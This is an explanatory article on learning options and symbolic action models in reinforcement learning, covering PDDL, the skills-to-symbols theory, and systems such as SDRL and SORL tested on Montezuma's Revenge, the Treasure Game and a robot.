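# Learning symbolic action models and options in reinforcement learning to make policies interpretable and transferable

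## Policies, options, symbols and action models

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to act in ways that earn reward. In deep reinforcement learning, the agent stores what it learns in a neural network. Such networks play many video games better than people do, but nobody can tell from their weights what the agent will do next or why, and an agent that has mastered one task often fails at a slightly different one. One line of research tries to address both problems by adding symbols. The agent divides its behaviour into reusable skills, records in a formal language when each skill works and what it changes, and passes that record to a planning program. This approach combines reinforcement learning with automated planning, a field that grew out of robot research around 1970.

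### The decision problem

Researchers usually state a reinforcement-learning task as a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a probability P(s′ | s, a) of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward for each step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, and not on how the agent got there. A policy, written π, is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

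G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

A common example is the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari 2600 platform game. The state is the picture on the screen and the actions are joystick moves. *Creativity of AI* (Zhuo, Deng and colleagues, 2021) describes rewards of 100 for fetching a key, 300 for opening a door, and 0 for anything else. The best route goes down the ladders to the key and back up to the door, for a total of 400.

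This task is easy for a person but hard for a learning program. According to *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026), getting from the start to the key takes about 70 joystick decisions. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 100 on the 70th step is worth only about 50 at the start, but the bigger problem is that an agent moving at random rarely reaches the key. DQN, the deep network known for beating people at many Atari games, learned nothing here because its exploration never reached a reward, as *Learning Representations in Model-Free Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains.

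### Options

Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, gave reinforcement learning a larger unit of action, which they called an option. An option is a triple ⟨I, π, β⟩:

- the initiation set I contains the states in which the agent may start the option;
- π is the option's own policy, which picks the actions while the option runs;
- the termination condition β gives, for each state, the probability that the option stops there.

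Their example is an option for opening a door. The initiation set contains the states in which a door is present, the policy π has the agent reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and the termination condition is met when the door is open. Once the agent has picked an option, it follows π for every action until the option stops. After each action, the option stops with probability β(s), where s is the state just reached. When it stops, the agent picks again. An ordinary action also counts as an option that always lasts one step, so an agent can choose among ordinary actions and longer options.

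The meta-policy is the rule that picks the next option. It can be another network. *Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kulkarni, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2016) describes an early agent for *Montezuma's Revenge* in which an upper network sets a goal and a lower network chooses joystick moves until the agent reaches the goal or the episode ends. The meta-policy can also be a planner, which uses symbols to choose options.

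Options can be useful without symbols. Lintunen and Machado's agent, Wayfarer, learns its options from screen images alone, and it reaches the key by running a handful of them in sequence. In October 2026 it had the best results on ten especially hard Atari games among agents that learn from a single stream of play. But its options are outputs of a network, identified by number. Nothing in option 9 describes what it does, so Lintunen and Machado ran it from several starting points and saw that it goes right and down the ladder.

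To plan with options, an agent must predict what each one will do. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria et al., 2025), a survey of the field, defines an option model as a pair of functions. One gives the discounted probability that an option started in state s will end in state s′, and the other gives the expected reward along the way. When the states are screen images or a robot's sensor readings, there are so many of them that such a model is hard to learn or plan with.

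### Symbols and the labelling function

Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez (2018), in *From Skills to Symbols*, argue that an agent with large actions also needs a coarser view of the state. They imagine a robot that must fetch a key and open a lock, in a small grid, in a much larger grid, and in a real room with real motors and cameras. Without skills the three problems differ enormously in difficulty. Give each robot skills for approaching the key, picking it up, approaching the lock and opening it, and all three shrink to the same four yes-or-no facts: whether the robot is near the key, whether it is next to the lock, whether it holds the key, and whether the lock is open. (They also prove which symbols a given set of skills requires.)

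Each of those facts is a symbol. They define a symbol as the name for both a test τ on low-level states and the set of states that pass it, Z = {s ∈ S | τ(s) = True}. For instance, *AtTable13* names every state in which the robot counts as being at one particular table. "And", "or" and "not" on symbols then correspond to the intersection, union and complement of their sets. A proposition, such as *DoorClosed*, is a symbol with no slots for objects. A predicate has such slots, as in *DoorClosed(X)*, so one predicate covers every door in a building.

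The labelling function F takes a low-level state, here the game screen, and returns the set of symbols true in it. For the first room, Zhuo and colleagues use five propositions. Four give the player's location (middle ladder, right ladder, left ladder, right door), and the fifth, *keyexist*, is true while the key is still in the room. Five propositions allow 2⁵ = 32 combinations, but at most ten can occur because the player is never in two places at once. The propositions leave out everything else on the screen, including the skull that can kill the player.

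Either someone supplies F or the agent learns it. *TopoExplore* (2026), a paper on exploration, uses a hand-built function that reads possession of the key directly from the game's memory. The function finds a door by colour, and requires at least 12 matching pixels in a column and three adjacent columns, because a looser test would confuse doors with keys and ropes. *Deep Abstract Q-Networks* (2017) uses a larger hand-made vocabulary for the game as a whole, with 12 attributes: the player's location, the presence of each of four keys and six doors, and the number of keys in hand. In *SDRL*, Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2018) assume that a pre-trained function is available, arguing that computer vision has made object recognition relatively easy.

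### Action models and planning

An action model is a symbolic description of what must be true before an action and what changes after it. The format goes back to *STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970), which describes a problem solver for robots. Each STRIPS operator has a name, preconditions and effects, and the effects are written as a list of statements to add and a list to delete. Operators list only what changes, and everything else stays the same by default. An earlier system needed explicit axioms for everything an action leaves unchanged, such as the fact that boxes stay put when the robot moves.

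PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, turned this into a common standard. Ghallab, Howe and colleagues (*PDDL*, 1998) wrote it for a planning competition, so that different planners could work on the same problems. They meant it to express the "physics" of a domain, meaning which actions are possible and what they do, without advice on which to choose. Maria Fox and Derek Long later extended the language to handle numerical variables, according to the *PDDL2.1* web page of the International Conference on Automated Planning and Scheduling (ICAPS). Reinforcement learning needs such variables to keep track of reward.

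Zhuo and colleagues write an action model as a tuple (name, pre⁺, pre⁻, eff⁺, eff⁻). The agent can execute the action in a symbolic state s if s contains everything in pre⁺ and nothing in pre⁻. The next state is then

s′ = (s − eff⁻) ∪ eff⁺

In words: take the symbols that are true now, remove those the action makes false, and add those it makes true. Their model for picking up the key, set out in PDDL, looks like this:

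```
(:action act5
  :precondition (and (atLeftLadder) (keyexist))
  :effect (and (not (keyexist))
               (increase (quality) 100)))
```

Here *quality* is the running total of reward. Suppose s = {atLeftLadder, keyexist}. Both preconditions hold, so the action is available. The set eff⁻ is {keyexist}, and eff⁺ adds no proposition, so s′ = ({atLeftLadder, keyexist} − {keyexist}) ∪ ∅ = {atLeftLadder}, and the total rises by 100. The player is still at the left ladder because no effect changes the location. The absence of *keyexist* now also means that the player has the key.

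A planner takes a starting state, a goal and a set of action models, and searches for a sequence of actions that leads from one to the other. It does so by applying the update rule over and over, without touching the game. With a start at the middle ladder and a goal of 400 points, six actions suffice:

| Action | Symbols true afterwards | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | atMiddleLadder, keyexist | 0 |
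| go to the right ladder | atRightLadder, keyexist | 0 |
| go to the left ladder | atLeftLadder, keyexist | 0 |
| pick up the key | atLeftLadder | 100 |
| return to the right ladder | atRightLadder | 100 |
| return to the middle ladder | atMiddleLadder | 100 |
| go to the right door | atRightDoor | 400 |

Nilsson and Fikes warned readers not to confuse an operator, which is used for planning, with the routine that makes the robot act. Similarly, an action model is used for planning while an option controls how the agent acts, and the two need not match one to one. The agent uses the same skill to walk from the middle ladder to the right door whether or not it has the key, but it earns 300 with the key and nothing without it, so Zhuo and colleagues have two action models for this one option.

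An action model can also be wrong, or at least incomplete. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) mentions that the key in the first room comes back after a while, but no action in the table makes *keyexist* true again. A player who dies in the first room also restarts at the entrance and keeps the key, so *Deep Abstract Q-Networks* lists grabbing the key and then dying on purpose as a valid way out. A planner with only these six models would never find this shortcut.

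### What a symbolic layer might improve

Zhuo and colleagues name three weaknesses of deep reinforcement learning: people cannot read the policies, the policies transfer poorly to new tasks, and learning them takes a lot of data. Five years later, *LLM-assisted Semantic Option Discovery for Facilitating Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) builds on that work and still starts from the same three weaknesses.

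The most direct argument for symbols is that they make a policy easier to read. Someone who wonders why the player walks away from the door at the start can see from the action models that the door gives a reward only after the player has picked up the key. But the action models explain only the choice of options. Within each option, a network still picks the joystick moves, and it is as opaque as before.

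Action models may help with transfer because they separate the domain from the goal. If the goal changes but the environment does not, the agent can keep its models and plan again. Konidaris and colleagues give this as the reason to learn a model when an agent will face many goals in one environment. Yao and colleagues give the example of an office robot that can deliver coffee and should not have to relearn its way around to deliver juice. Transfer to a changed environment is harder because the old models may no longer be accurate there. Skills can also transfer without symbols. Lintunen and Machado took options from a point in training when Wayfarer had seen only the first room, and with them it went down ladders and along ropes in rooms that were new to it.

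This game takes a great deal of data to learn. In *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025), an agent with a bonus for exploring needed 20 million steps to get a non-trivial score, and an older method of the same type needed 50 million. Symbols might help because the agent can reward itself for every change in the symbolic state. It can practise reaching the right ladder long before the game gives any reward, and then it has to get six decisions right instead of well over 70.

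Klissarov and colleagues point out that finding a good set of options can take more data and computation than solving the task directly, so the search may be worthwhile only if the agent reuses the options it found. A fixed set of options can also exclude the best policy. In their example, a stuck door needs an odd push and jiggle that the agent's door-opening skill does not include.

### Models, explanations and programs

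People use "interpretable" for several different combinations of symbols and reinforcement learning, and the differences matter for what a reader may conclude from each.

A symbolic model of an agent's skills, like the one in the table above, lists the conditions each option requires and the effects it produces. The agent uses the model to decide what to do, so a serious error in it tends to show up as a failed plan. Lyu and colleagues describe their system of this kind as interpretable by construction at the task level.

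A symbolic description fitted to a trained agent plays no part in the agent's decisions. For example, a researcher might train a network, record what it does, and then fit a small decision tree to the record. Even large errors in the tree would not change how the agent plays, so readers have to check how closely the tree matches the network.

A policy can also be a program or a set of rules, such as "if the player is at the left ladder and the key exists, jump left". The agent runs the same text that people read, so the text describes its behaviour accurately, though a long program may still be hard to follow. Klissarov and colleagues note that a program can serve as an option or as the meta-policy, so one agent may well mix these approaches.

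"Learned" is equally ambiguous, because it can apply to the symbols, the skills, the action models or any combination of them. Konidaris and colleagues gave their robot its skills, and the robot learned the symbols and the action model. Lyu and colleagues wrote the action model by hand and had the agent learn the skills. Zhuo and colleagues had the agent learn both skills and action models, but people chose the propositions and supplied F.

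## Which symbols an agent needs for the skills it has

Robot designers usually choose symbols first, such as *DoorClosed*, and then write the vision and motor programs that connect them to the robot. Konidaris and colleagues object that a designer can test a motor skill by running it, but has no similar way to test a vocabulary chosen by intuition on its own. They instead take a set of options as given and ask which symbols a planner needs in order to use them.

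They answer that the options and the environment together determine which symbols an agent needs. For example, if a robot's skills move it to the middle of each wall in a room, a planner needs symbols such as *AtLeftWall*. If its skills in the same room instead follow a wall to the next corner or door, the planner needs symbols such as *LowerLeftCorner*.

### Deciding whether a plan can be executed

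The theory starts from the question of whether an agent that is somewhere in a set of states Z can be certain of getting through a whole list of options o₁, o₂, …, oₙ. If it can, the plan is feasible. Konidaris and colleagues treat the goal as one more option, which does nothing and can start only in a goal state, so a feasible plan that ends with this option also reaches the goal.

They need three definitions:

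- The precondition of an option o is the symbol that names its initiation set, I(o).
- The image of a set X under o is the set of states in which the agent might end up after running o from somewhere in X. In symbols, Im(X, o) = {s′ | P(s′ | s, o) > 0 for some s in X}.
- The effect set, Effect(o), is the image of the whole initiation set. It contains every state in which o can possibly end.

The agent can be certain of starting the first option only if every state in Z belongs to that option's initiation set, that is, if Z ⊆ I(o₁). Running o₁ leaves it somewhere in Z₁ = Im(Z, o₁). It can be certain of starting the second option only if Z₁ ⊆ I(o₂), and running that one leaves it somewhere in Z₂ = Im(Z₁, o₂). The same reasoning carries on down the list. With Z₀ = Z, the plan is feasible exactly when

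Zᵢ₋₁ ⊆ I(oᵢ) for every i from 1 to n.

This test uses only the start set, the initiation sets and the images, so a vocabulary that can express preconditions and compute images is enough to judge a plan of any length.

Preconditions and images are also necessary for a method that has to work in every environment. The condition above is an "if and only if", so any other correct test has to agree with it on every plan. Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez (2014) acknowledge in *Constructing Symbolic Representations for High-Level Planning* that a particular environment may allow a shortcut. For example, if every option set a row of bits showing which options can run next, an agent could read the bits and ignore the images. But they argue that an adversary could always construct another environment in which the shortcut gives wrong answers.

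### Subgoal options and the plan graph

Images can be too complicated for any compact set of symbols to describe. For example, an option might send each of infinitely many start states to its own arbitrary end state. The theory is therefore practical only when the options behave regularly.

The simplest regular case is a subgoal option, which takes the agent to the same small region wherever it started. The planner can then use the effect set in place of the image. In Konidaris and colleagues' strong version of this condition, Im(X, o) = Effect(o) for every start set X inside I(o). In their weak version, the two sets may differ as long as the difference never changes whether another option can start. For example, a hand reaching for a button stops slightly further left when it comes from the left than when it comes from the right. This breaks the strong condition, but the weak one still holds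 if the agent can press the button from both places.

With subgoal options, a plan graph is enough for planning. It has one node for each option, and an edge from i to j if Effect(oᵢ) ⊆ I(oⱼ). Building the graph for n options takes about n² comparisons. The agent can then discard the effect and initiation sets and plan by finding a path through the graph, but only for goals that contain the whole effect set of some option.

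Take an agent that moves along a line and has three options:

| Option | Can start in | Ends in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | [0, 4] | [5, 6] |
| 2 | [4.5, 7] | [8, 9] |
| 3 | [8.5, 10] | (not needed here) |

The interval [5, 6] lies inside [4.5, 7], so the agent can always run option 2 after option 1, and the graph has an edge from 1 to 2. But [8, 9] does not lie entirely inside [8.5, 10]. After option 2, the agent might stop at 8.2, where it cannot start option 3, so the graph has no edge from 2 to 3 even though the two intervals overlap.

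The option "walk through the door you are facing" fails even the weak condition. Suppose a hall has one door to a kitchen and one to a study, and another option, "fill the kettle", can start anywhere in the kitchen. The walking option's effect set covers both rooms, so it does not fit inside the initiation set of "fill the kettle", and the graph has no edge between the two options. The planner would therefore reject a plan to walk through the kitchen door and then fill the kettle, even though an agent facing that door is certain to end up in the kitchen.

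Konidaris and colleagues fix this by splitting the option. The agent divides the initiation set by which door it faces, which gives two options, "walk through the kitchen door" and "walk through the study door". Each leads to one room, so the graph can have an edge from the first option to "fill the kettle". Both options use the same policy as before to move the legs. Splitting is practical if there are only a few doors, since every door adds another option to the graph.

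### Abstract subgoals and the PDDL file

A robot that picks up a bottle changes the positions of the bottle and its own arm. It doesn't move every other object in the room to a fixed place, so picking up is not a subgoal option in the sense above. Picking up has an abstract subgoal, which means it sets some state variables to target values and leaves the rest unchanged. The variables that an option changes form its mask. These definitions assume a factored state, meaning one already divided into separate variables.

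To compute the image of such an option, Konidaris and colleagues use an operation called projection. Project(X, v) takes the set X and drops every restriction on the variables in v. Then

Im(X, o) = Effect(o) ∩ Project(X, mask(o)).

The agent discards what it knew about the variables the option changes, keeps what it knew about all the others, and adds the option's effects.

An invented example shows how this becomes a PDDL file. A robot has a position (x, y), and a door has an angle. The robot has four options: go to the door, go to the lamp, open the door, and close the door. It can open the door only when the door is closed and the robot is next to it.

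1. *Find the factors.* A factor is a group of variables that exactly the same options change. Both "go" options change x and y together, so these two form one factor. The door angle forms another.
2. *Make the symbols.* Each option's effect set supplies a symbol for each factor that the option changes. The four options give at-door, at-lamp, door-open and door-closed.
3. *Write the effects.* An option makes its own symbols true and makes any other symbols for the same factors false. Going to the lamp adds at-lamp and deletes at-door. The door symbols keep their values.
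4. *Write the preconditions.* The program tries combinations of symbols, with no two for the same factor, and keeps those whose states all lie inside the option's initiation set. For opening the door, at-door together with door-closed passes.

The action model for opening the door is then:

```
(:action open-door
  :precondition (and (at-door) (door-closed))
  :effect (and (door-open) (not (door-closed))))
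```

The actual program numbers its symbols, and people have to look at the states behind symbol17 to find out what it means.

The file can become very large when an option's outcome links several factors. Suppose an option ends either at the door with the door open or at the lamp with the door closed. Separate symbols for position and door would lose this link, so the program makes a joint symbol, plus extra symbols for what remains known after a later option overwrites one of the factors. If k factors are linked this way, the number of symbols can grow like 2ᵏ, a worst case that Konidaris and colleagues call "potentially disastrous". They expect the method to be worthwhile when factors are few and mostly independent, and they add that a domain usually needs these properties anyway to have a compact PDDL description.

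### What the proofs guarantee

If every option meets the strong condition for abstract subgoals, the PDDL model is *sound*: after any plan, the symbols it predicts correspond to exactly the set of states the agent could be in. If the options meet only the weak condition, the model is *suitable*. Its predicted set of states may then be inexact, but it still correctly predicts which options can run next, and so whether any plan is feasible.

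Both results assume that:

- someone has supplied the options, or the agent has already learned them;
- the agent, or a person, has split the options so that one of the two conditions holds;
- the initiation sets, effect sets and masks are exactly right;
- the state contains everything relevant, with nothing hidden from the agent.

The guarantee covers only feasibility, so a feasible plan may still be a poor one. The proofs also don't show that people will understand the symbols.

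Konidaris and colleagues first tried the construction on the Playroom, a simulated room with a monkey and five objects: a light switch, a bell, a ball and two buttons. The agent moves an eye, a hand and a marker, and its state consists of 33 continuous numbers. Of its 20 options, 15 move the eye, hand or marker over one of the objects, and the other five interact with an object. To make the monkey cry out, the agent has to turn on the music, which requires light, then switch off the light and throw the ball at the bell.

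A short program turned handwritten initiation and effect sets into PDDL in about half a second, with six factors and 20 symbols. FF, a standard planner, then found the 13-step plan for the monkey in 2.77 milliseconds, and the plan works for any arrangement of the objects. A simple search that used the sets directly took 3.15 seconds. FF is also much more sophisticated than that search, so symbols alone do not account for the thousandfold difference.

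In the next test, the agent collected 5,000 positive and negative examples for each set and learned the sets as decision trees. The trees looked right to a person, but a planner could not use them. In the Playroom, the hand can press a button from up to 0.05 units away, and the option that moves the hand to the button stops within that same distance, so its effect set only just fits inside the initiation set for pressing. The learned initiation set for pressing the green button reached only to about 0.046 units on one side. A hand that stops at 0.048 units can press the button but falls outside the learned set, so the planner rules out pressing the button after moving the hand. The third assumption on the list therefore fails when the agent learns the sets from data.

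### From sets to probabilities

*Symbol Acquisition for Probabilistic High-Level Planning* (Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez) gives three reasons why sets work badly when an agent has to learn them. The planner treats each learned set as exactly correct, gives rare outcomes as much weight as common ones, and can determine only whether a plan is certain to work, although nearly every real plan has some chance of failing.

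The agent on the line runs into all three problems. Option 2 ends somewhere in [8, 9], and option 3 can start from 8.5 upwards. If the endings are spread uniformly, the chance that the agent can continue is

P(2 → 3) = ∫ P(s ∈ I(o₃)) · Effect(o₂)(s) ds = (9 − 8.5) / (9 − 8) = 0.5,

where Effect(o₂) is now a probability distribution. The step from 1 to 2 has probability 1, so the whole plan works half the time, although the set test rejected it. Now suppose that the endings cluster towards 9, with density 2(s − 8). The effect set is still [8, 9], but the same integral gives 0.75. So the sets do not contain enough information to work out the chance of success, and the agent needs the distributions.

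Distributions also make small errors less damaging. If the agent wrongly learns that option 1 ends uniformly in [4.4, 6], the set test removes the edge to option 2, whereas the probability that option 2 can run next drops only from 1 to about 0.94.

The probabilistic theory has two kinds of symbol. One names a distribution over the states where the agent may start or end up. The other names a function that gives, for each state, the probability that a condition holds there, for example that a certain option can start. Konidaris and colleagues prove that preconditions and images, redefined in this way, are enough to compute the probability of completing any plan. The agent applies the images in order and multiplies the probabilities of the steps. If it has an estimate of each option's reward, it can also add up the plan's expected reward. The result is a file in PPDDL, an extension of PDDL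 in which an action can have several outcomes, each with a probability.

The strong condition is more demanding in the probabilistic version, where an option must lead to the same possible end states with the same probabilities wherever it starts. The set version required only the same set of possible end states. The guarantee covers only fixed sequences of options. If one of them cannot start, the file marks the whole plan as failed. Konidaris and colleagues left plans with a fallback to later work.

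They draw practical advice for designing skills from this. A good skill is like a funnel in that it can start from many states and ends in few, preferably inside the initiation sets of the skills that should follow it. It must also be very reliable, because the success probabilities of the steps in a plan multiply. A plan of 42 options works about 66% of the time if each step succeeds 99% of the time, but only about 12% of the time if each succeeds 95% of the time.

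### A computer game and a robot

In the Treasure Game, a platform game, the agent pulls handles to open doors, fetches a key, unlocks a bolt, takes the treasure and climbs back to the start. The shortest full solution takes 42 options. The state is nine numbers, such as positions and handle angles. Konidaris and colleagues wrote nine options by hand, including "go left" and "climb the ladder". The agent ran 4,000 randomly chosen options and compared the state before and after each one. It then split the options by clustering their outcomes, a statistical version of splitting the door option. This gave 39 options, seven factors, 30 symbols and 345 action models.

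One of the models describes a jump to the left from a block in the middle of the screen. The agent lands on a ledge with probability 0.53 and falls to the floor with probability 0.47. With the finished file, a standard probabilistic planner needed 35 milliseconds to plan how to get the key and 181 milliseconds to plan the whole game, which takes about 3,800 elementary moves.

Many of the 345 action models describe situations that can never happen. For example, the agent had stood in only one place at the height of the top ladder, and it had always been able to climb down from there. It therefore inferred that it could climb down from anywhere at that height, including from inside solid blocks. These errors don't harm planning, since the agent never gets into those blocks, but they make the file harder to read.

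The most ambitious test used a real two-armed robot, called Anathema Device, which had to move a bottle between a cooler and a cupboard. A switch controlled a lamp inside the cupboard, and when the lamp was on, its glare kept the robot from seeing the bottle. The open cupboard door blocked the way to the switch, and the robot could not open either container while holding the bottle. These constraints followed from the layout of the room and the build of the robot, and nobody had written them into the skills.

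The robot learned from only 167 skill executions, which the researchers chose by hand to get even coverage. They compressed its depth images, position and joint angles into 30 numbers. From these it learned 12 action models, which make sense to someone who has seen pictures of the symbols. For instance, to take the bottle from the cupboard, the robot must be at the cupboard with its hands free, the door must be open and the lamp off, and there must be no bottle in the cooler. The model has no symbol for "bottle in the cupboard", but the bottle can only be in the cooler, in the cupboard or in the hand, so it must be in the cupboard if it is in neither of the other two places.

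A planner found a plan for each direction in 5 milliseconds or less. When the bottle was in the cooler, the robot opened the cooler, drove to the cupboard, switched off the lamp, and opened the door before going back for the bottle. It had to prepare the cupboard first because it could not have done so while holding the bottle.

The model also contained mistakes. For example, it gave a 4% chance that driving to the cupboard would flip the light switch, because image compression had distorted a single observation. The robot's skills relied on printed markers to find handles, and because the theory requires that nothing be hidden, the researchers added a simple memory that filled in whatever the robot could not currently see. They call the experiment a very limited demonstration in an environment engineered for simplicity.

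The symbols are also specific to one environment. In an office building, the robot would have to relearn the pick-up skill for every object in every location. Later work on portable symbols addresses this problem.

### Agents that find their own options

In all these experiments, people supplied the skills. In *Learning High-Level Planning Symbols from Intrinsically Motivated Experience*, Oddi, Rasconi and colleagues (2019) instead used GRAIL, a robot learning system that acquires its own skills through intrinsic motivation, meaning rewards it generates for itself without an outside task. When GRAIL detects an interesting change in its environment, it stores the change as a goal and trains a separate skill to bring it about. It practices whichever skills improve its overall reliability fastest. Once a skill no longer fails, its data are used in the PDDL construction described above.

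The test environment was a row of six bulbs that light up when the robot touches them, subject to rules such as "bulb 3 lights only if bulb 2 is on". The learned action models depended heavily on how the program drew the boundaries of the learned sets. In one version, touching bulb 1 lit both bulb 1 and bulb 2. A standard decision tree could recognise this outcome from bulb 1 alone, so it left bulb 2 out of the effect set, and the resulting action model wrongly had the touch switching bulb 2 off. Oddi and colleagues fixed this with tighter boundaries that include the observed range of every variable the option changes. But the tighter boundaries also led to a model that required bulb 2 to be on before the robot could light bulb 4, when only bulb 3 mattered.

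The construction itself caused a different failure. In another version, bulb 1 would light only while bulb 2 was off, and the robot could not switch bulbs off. Neither method produced a model that included this condition. The construction makes symbols only from the effects of options, so if no option turns a bulb off, the vocabulary has no symbol for "off". The same would happen in the door example above if the robot could open the door but not close it. The proof that the vocabulary is complete covers only the situations that options bring about, so the vocabulary can lack a symbol for a condition that only the environment brings about.

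Sartor, Oddi and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesizing Evolving Symbolic Representations for Autonomous Systems*, ran the process in a loop. Their agent finds options, explores with them, builds a PPDDL file, and uses the file to plan where to explore next. They tested it on five mazes of the Treasure Game, starting with five elementary actions: up, down, left, right and interact. The agent made an option by repeating one action until another became possible, such as going left until it could go down. This method was enough to solve the game, though it is crude, as they acknowledge, and other agents look for abstract subgoals while they explore.

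They compared three ways of exploring. The agent acted at random, or planned its way to a randomly chosen state that it had visited before, or planned its way to one of the most distant states it had visited. After each of 15 cycles, they checked whether the current PPDDL file gave a plan that solved the game, and they repeated everything ten times. These are the approximate success rates towards the end:

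| Exploration | Two smaller mazes | Largest maze |
|---|---|---|
| random | 60–70% | at most 10% |
| plan to a random known state | 90–100% | at most 20% |
| plan to a distant known state | about 80% | 90% |

In the largest maze, random exploration hardly ever produced a usable model, so the quality of the symbols depended heavily on where the agent had been. Learning also took 48,000 option executions (15 cycles of 3,200), compared with the 4,000 that Konidaris and colleagues needed for their version of the game with hand-written options.

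The resulting models are big. In one medium-sized maze, the agent produced 26 symbols and 716 action models after ten cycles. Some symbols were also imprecise. The symbol for "on the top ladder" sometimes covered positions almost a floor lower, so the planner could leave out the first step of climbing down, which spoiled an otherwise correct plan. The agent also rebuilds the whole model from all its data in every cycle, which takes longer and longer. It still started from a ready-made list of variables, such as its own position and the angle of each lever.

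### Abstract states from the Bellman equation

Konidaris and colleagues derived their symbols from the question of whether a plan can be executed. Ahmetoglu, James and colleagues (2025), in *Skill-Driven Neurosymbolic State Abstractions*, derive theirs from the Bellman equation, on which most reinforcement learning rests. The equation defines the value of a state as the expected reward from the next action plus the discounted value of the state that follows:

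V(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) · E[R(s, a, s′) + γ^τ V(s′)].

Here a is an option, τ is the number of steps it takes, and E averages over the states s′ in which it might end. The agent cannot know s′ in advance, so it can only use averages over the possible end states. Ahmetoglu and colleagues conclude that an abstract state should be a distribution over low-level states. If s̄′ is the distribution of end states, then V(s̄′) can replace the average of V(s′). This is an approximation because it replaces the option's duration with its mean and ignores any link between how long the option takes and how good its end state is.

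Planning works only if the abstract states have the Markov property. In particular, each abstract state must determine which options are available. The ending of option 2 on the line fails this requirement because option 3 can start from only half of the interval [8, 9]. Ahmetoglu and colleagues split such an ending into parts, each with its own probability. On the line, these parts would be [8, 8.5) and [8.5, 9], with probability 0.5 each. The planner can then choose a different next option for each part, which gives the agent the fallback that the fixed sequences lacked.

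They also bound the error. Suppose that replacing a state s by its abstract state s̄ changes the expected reward of any option by at most ε_R, and changes the distribution of its endings by at most ε_T (the total absolute difference between the two distributions). Then the long-run value of choosing an option changes by at most

(ε_R + γ · V_max · ε_T) / (1 − γ),

where V_max is the largest possible value. This extends the earlier guarantee from whether a plan can run to how good it is. How much it promises depends on γ. Take rewards between 0 and 1, ε_R = 0 and ε_T = 0.01. With γ = 0.9, V_max is 10 and the error is at most 0.9. With γ = 0.99, V_max is 100 and the bound is 99, which rules out almost nothing. A model with small errors may still work well over long horizons, but this bound cannot show it.

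Ahmetoglu and colleagues added a neural network to handle images, and applied the method to a maze that the agent sees as pictures. They applied a second version, for options that change only some variables, to *Montezuma's Revenge*. The abstract states in this version combine separate symbols for factors such as the player's horizontal position, height and score. For example, jumping right connects two abstract states that differ only in the symbol for horizontal position.

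Other researchers also start from the skills but don't use a symbolic vocabulary. *Learning Abstract World Models for Value-preserving Planning with Options* (2024) pairs a given set of options with an abstract state that holds only the information needed to plan with them. One of its tests is a pinball game that the agent sees as pixels. The agent can plan with such a model, but the model doesn't include a list of preconditions and effects that a person could read.

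## Symbolic options learned together with action models

Konidaris and colleagues start with skills and derive the symbols from them. Other researchers fix the symbols first and let the agent learn skills that take it from one symbolic state to another. In the simplest version, people also write the action models, and the agent only has to learn how to carry out the actions they describe.

### Skills for hand-written action models

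To apply SDRL (Symbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning) to the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, Lyu and colleagues chose six locations, including the middle platform, the lower right ladder and the key. They then wrote rules for moving between the locations, taking the key and opening the door. The rules give 13 subtasks, each an option that leads from one symbolic state to another, such as "from the middle platform to the right door, with the key". Deep Q-networks learn the joystick moves.

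Nobody gives SDRL a goal such as "open the door". The planner only has to find a plan that promises more than the previous one, and learning goes round in a loop:

1. The planner proposes a sequence of subtasks. Untried subtasks start with a very high value, which gets them into plans.
2. The agent practises each subtask in the sequence and rewards itself for completing it.
3. The meta-controller checks how often the agent completed the subtask over the last 100 episodes. At 90% or more, the subtask counts for the reward it brings. Below 90%, it counts for a large penalty.
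4. The planner uses the new values to look for a better plan.

The hand-written rules can be rough because a move that the networks cannot learn collects penalties and drops out of the plans. This happened to three of the 13 subtasks, including going straight from the lower right ladder to the key. The agent learned the other ten, although its success rate on one of them, reaching a spot to the left of the skull, rose to 90% and then fell back to zero. The final plan used seven subtasks, and the agent completed each of them every time.

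Lyu and colleagues also prove that if the values converge, the loop ends with the best plan the rules allow. The proof does not cover whether the networks will learn the skills.

Over ten runs, SDRL found a plan for getting the key after about 0.5 million steps and reached the full 400 points after about 1.5 million. The baseline, h-DQN, is the two-network agent by Kulkarni and colleagues that uses objects such as the key or the door as goals. It still did not reliably reach 400 points after 2.5 million steps.

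A second test shows why it can help to leave the goal open. A taxi in a small grid earns 50 points for delivering a passenger and 10 for picking up a coupon, and loses a point for every move. The delivery reward falls by 5 after each stage of 2,000 episodes. From the eighth stage on, the best policy is to fetch the coupon and ignore the passenger. SDRL switched to this policy, while PEORL, an earlier system with delivery as its fixed goal, kept delivering passengers. SDRL started more slowly than PEORL because it first had to discover that delivering passengers earns points.

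### SORL's learning loop

Zhuo and colleagues designed SORL (Symbolic Options for Reinforcement Learning) so that the agent would learn the action models as well. Mu Jin is the first author of the 2022 conference version. People still supply the five propositions and the labelling function F, but the agent starts with no action models and only one option.

This first option, the global option, can start anywhere. It makes random joystick moves until the symbolic state changes. Suppose the player wanders from the middle ladder to the right ladder. The agent then stores a pair of symbolic states:

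s₁ = {atMiddleLadder, keyexist}, s₂ = {atRightLadder, keyexist}

It turns the pair into an action model by simple set operations:

- pre⁺ = s₁, everything that was true before
- pre⁻ = all propositions that were not true before
- eff⁺ = s₂ − s₁ = {atRightLadder}
- eff⁻ = s₁ − s₂ = {atMiddleLadder}

Each new pair of states gives exactly one new action model, so nobody has to set the number of models in advance. Zhuo and colleagues call this ability to keep adding models "creativity".

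The agent needs a symbolic option to bring about the change an action model describes. A symbolic option consists of preconditions, a policy and effects. It can start when its preconditions hold, and it ends when everything in eff⁺ is true and everything in eff⁻ is false. If the agent already has an option with the same effects, the new action model shares it. Otherwise the agent creates a new option with an untrained network.

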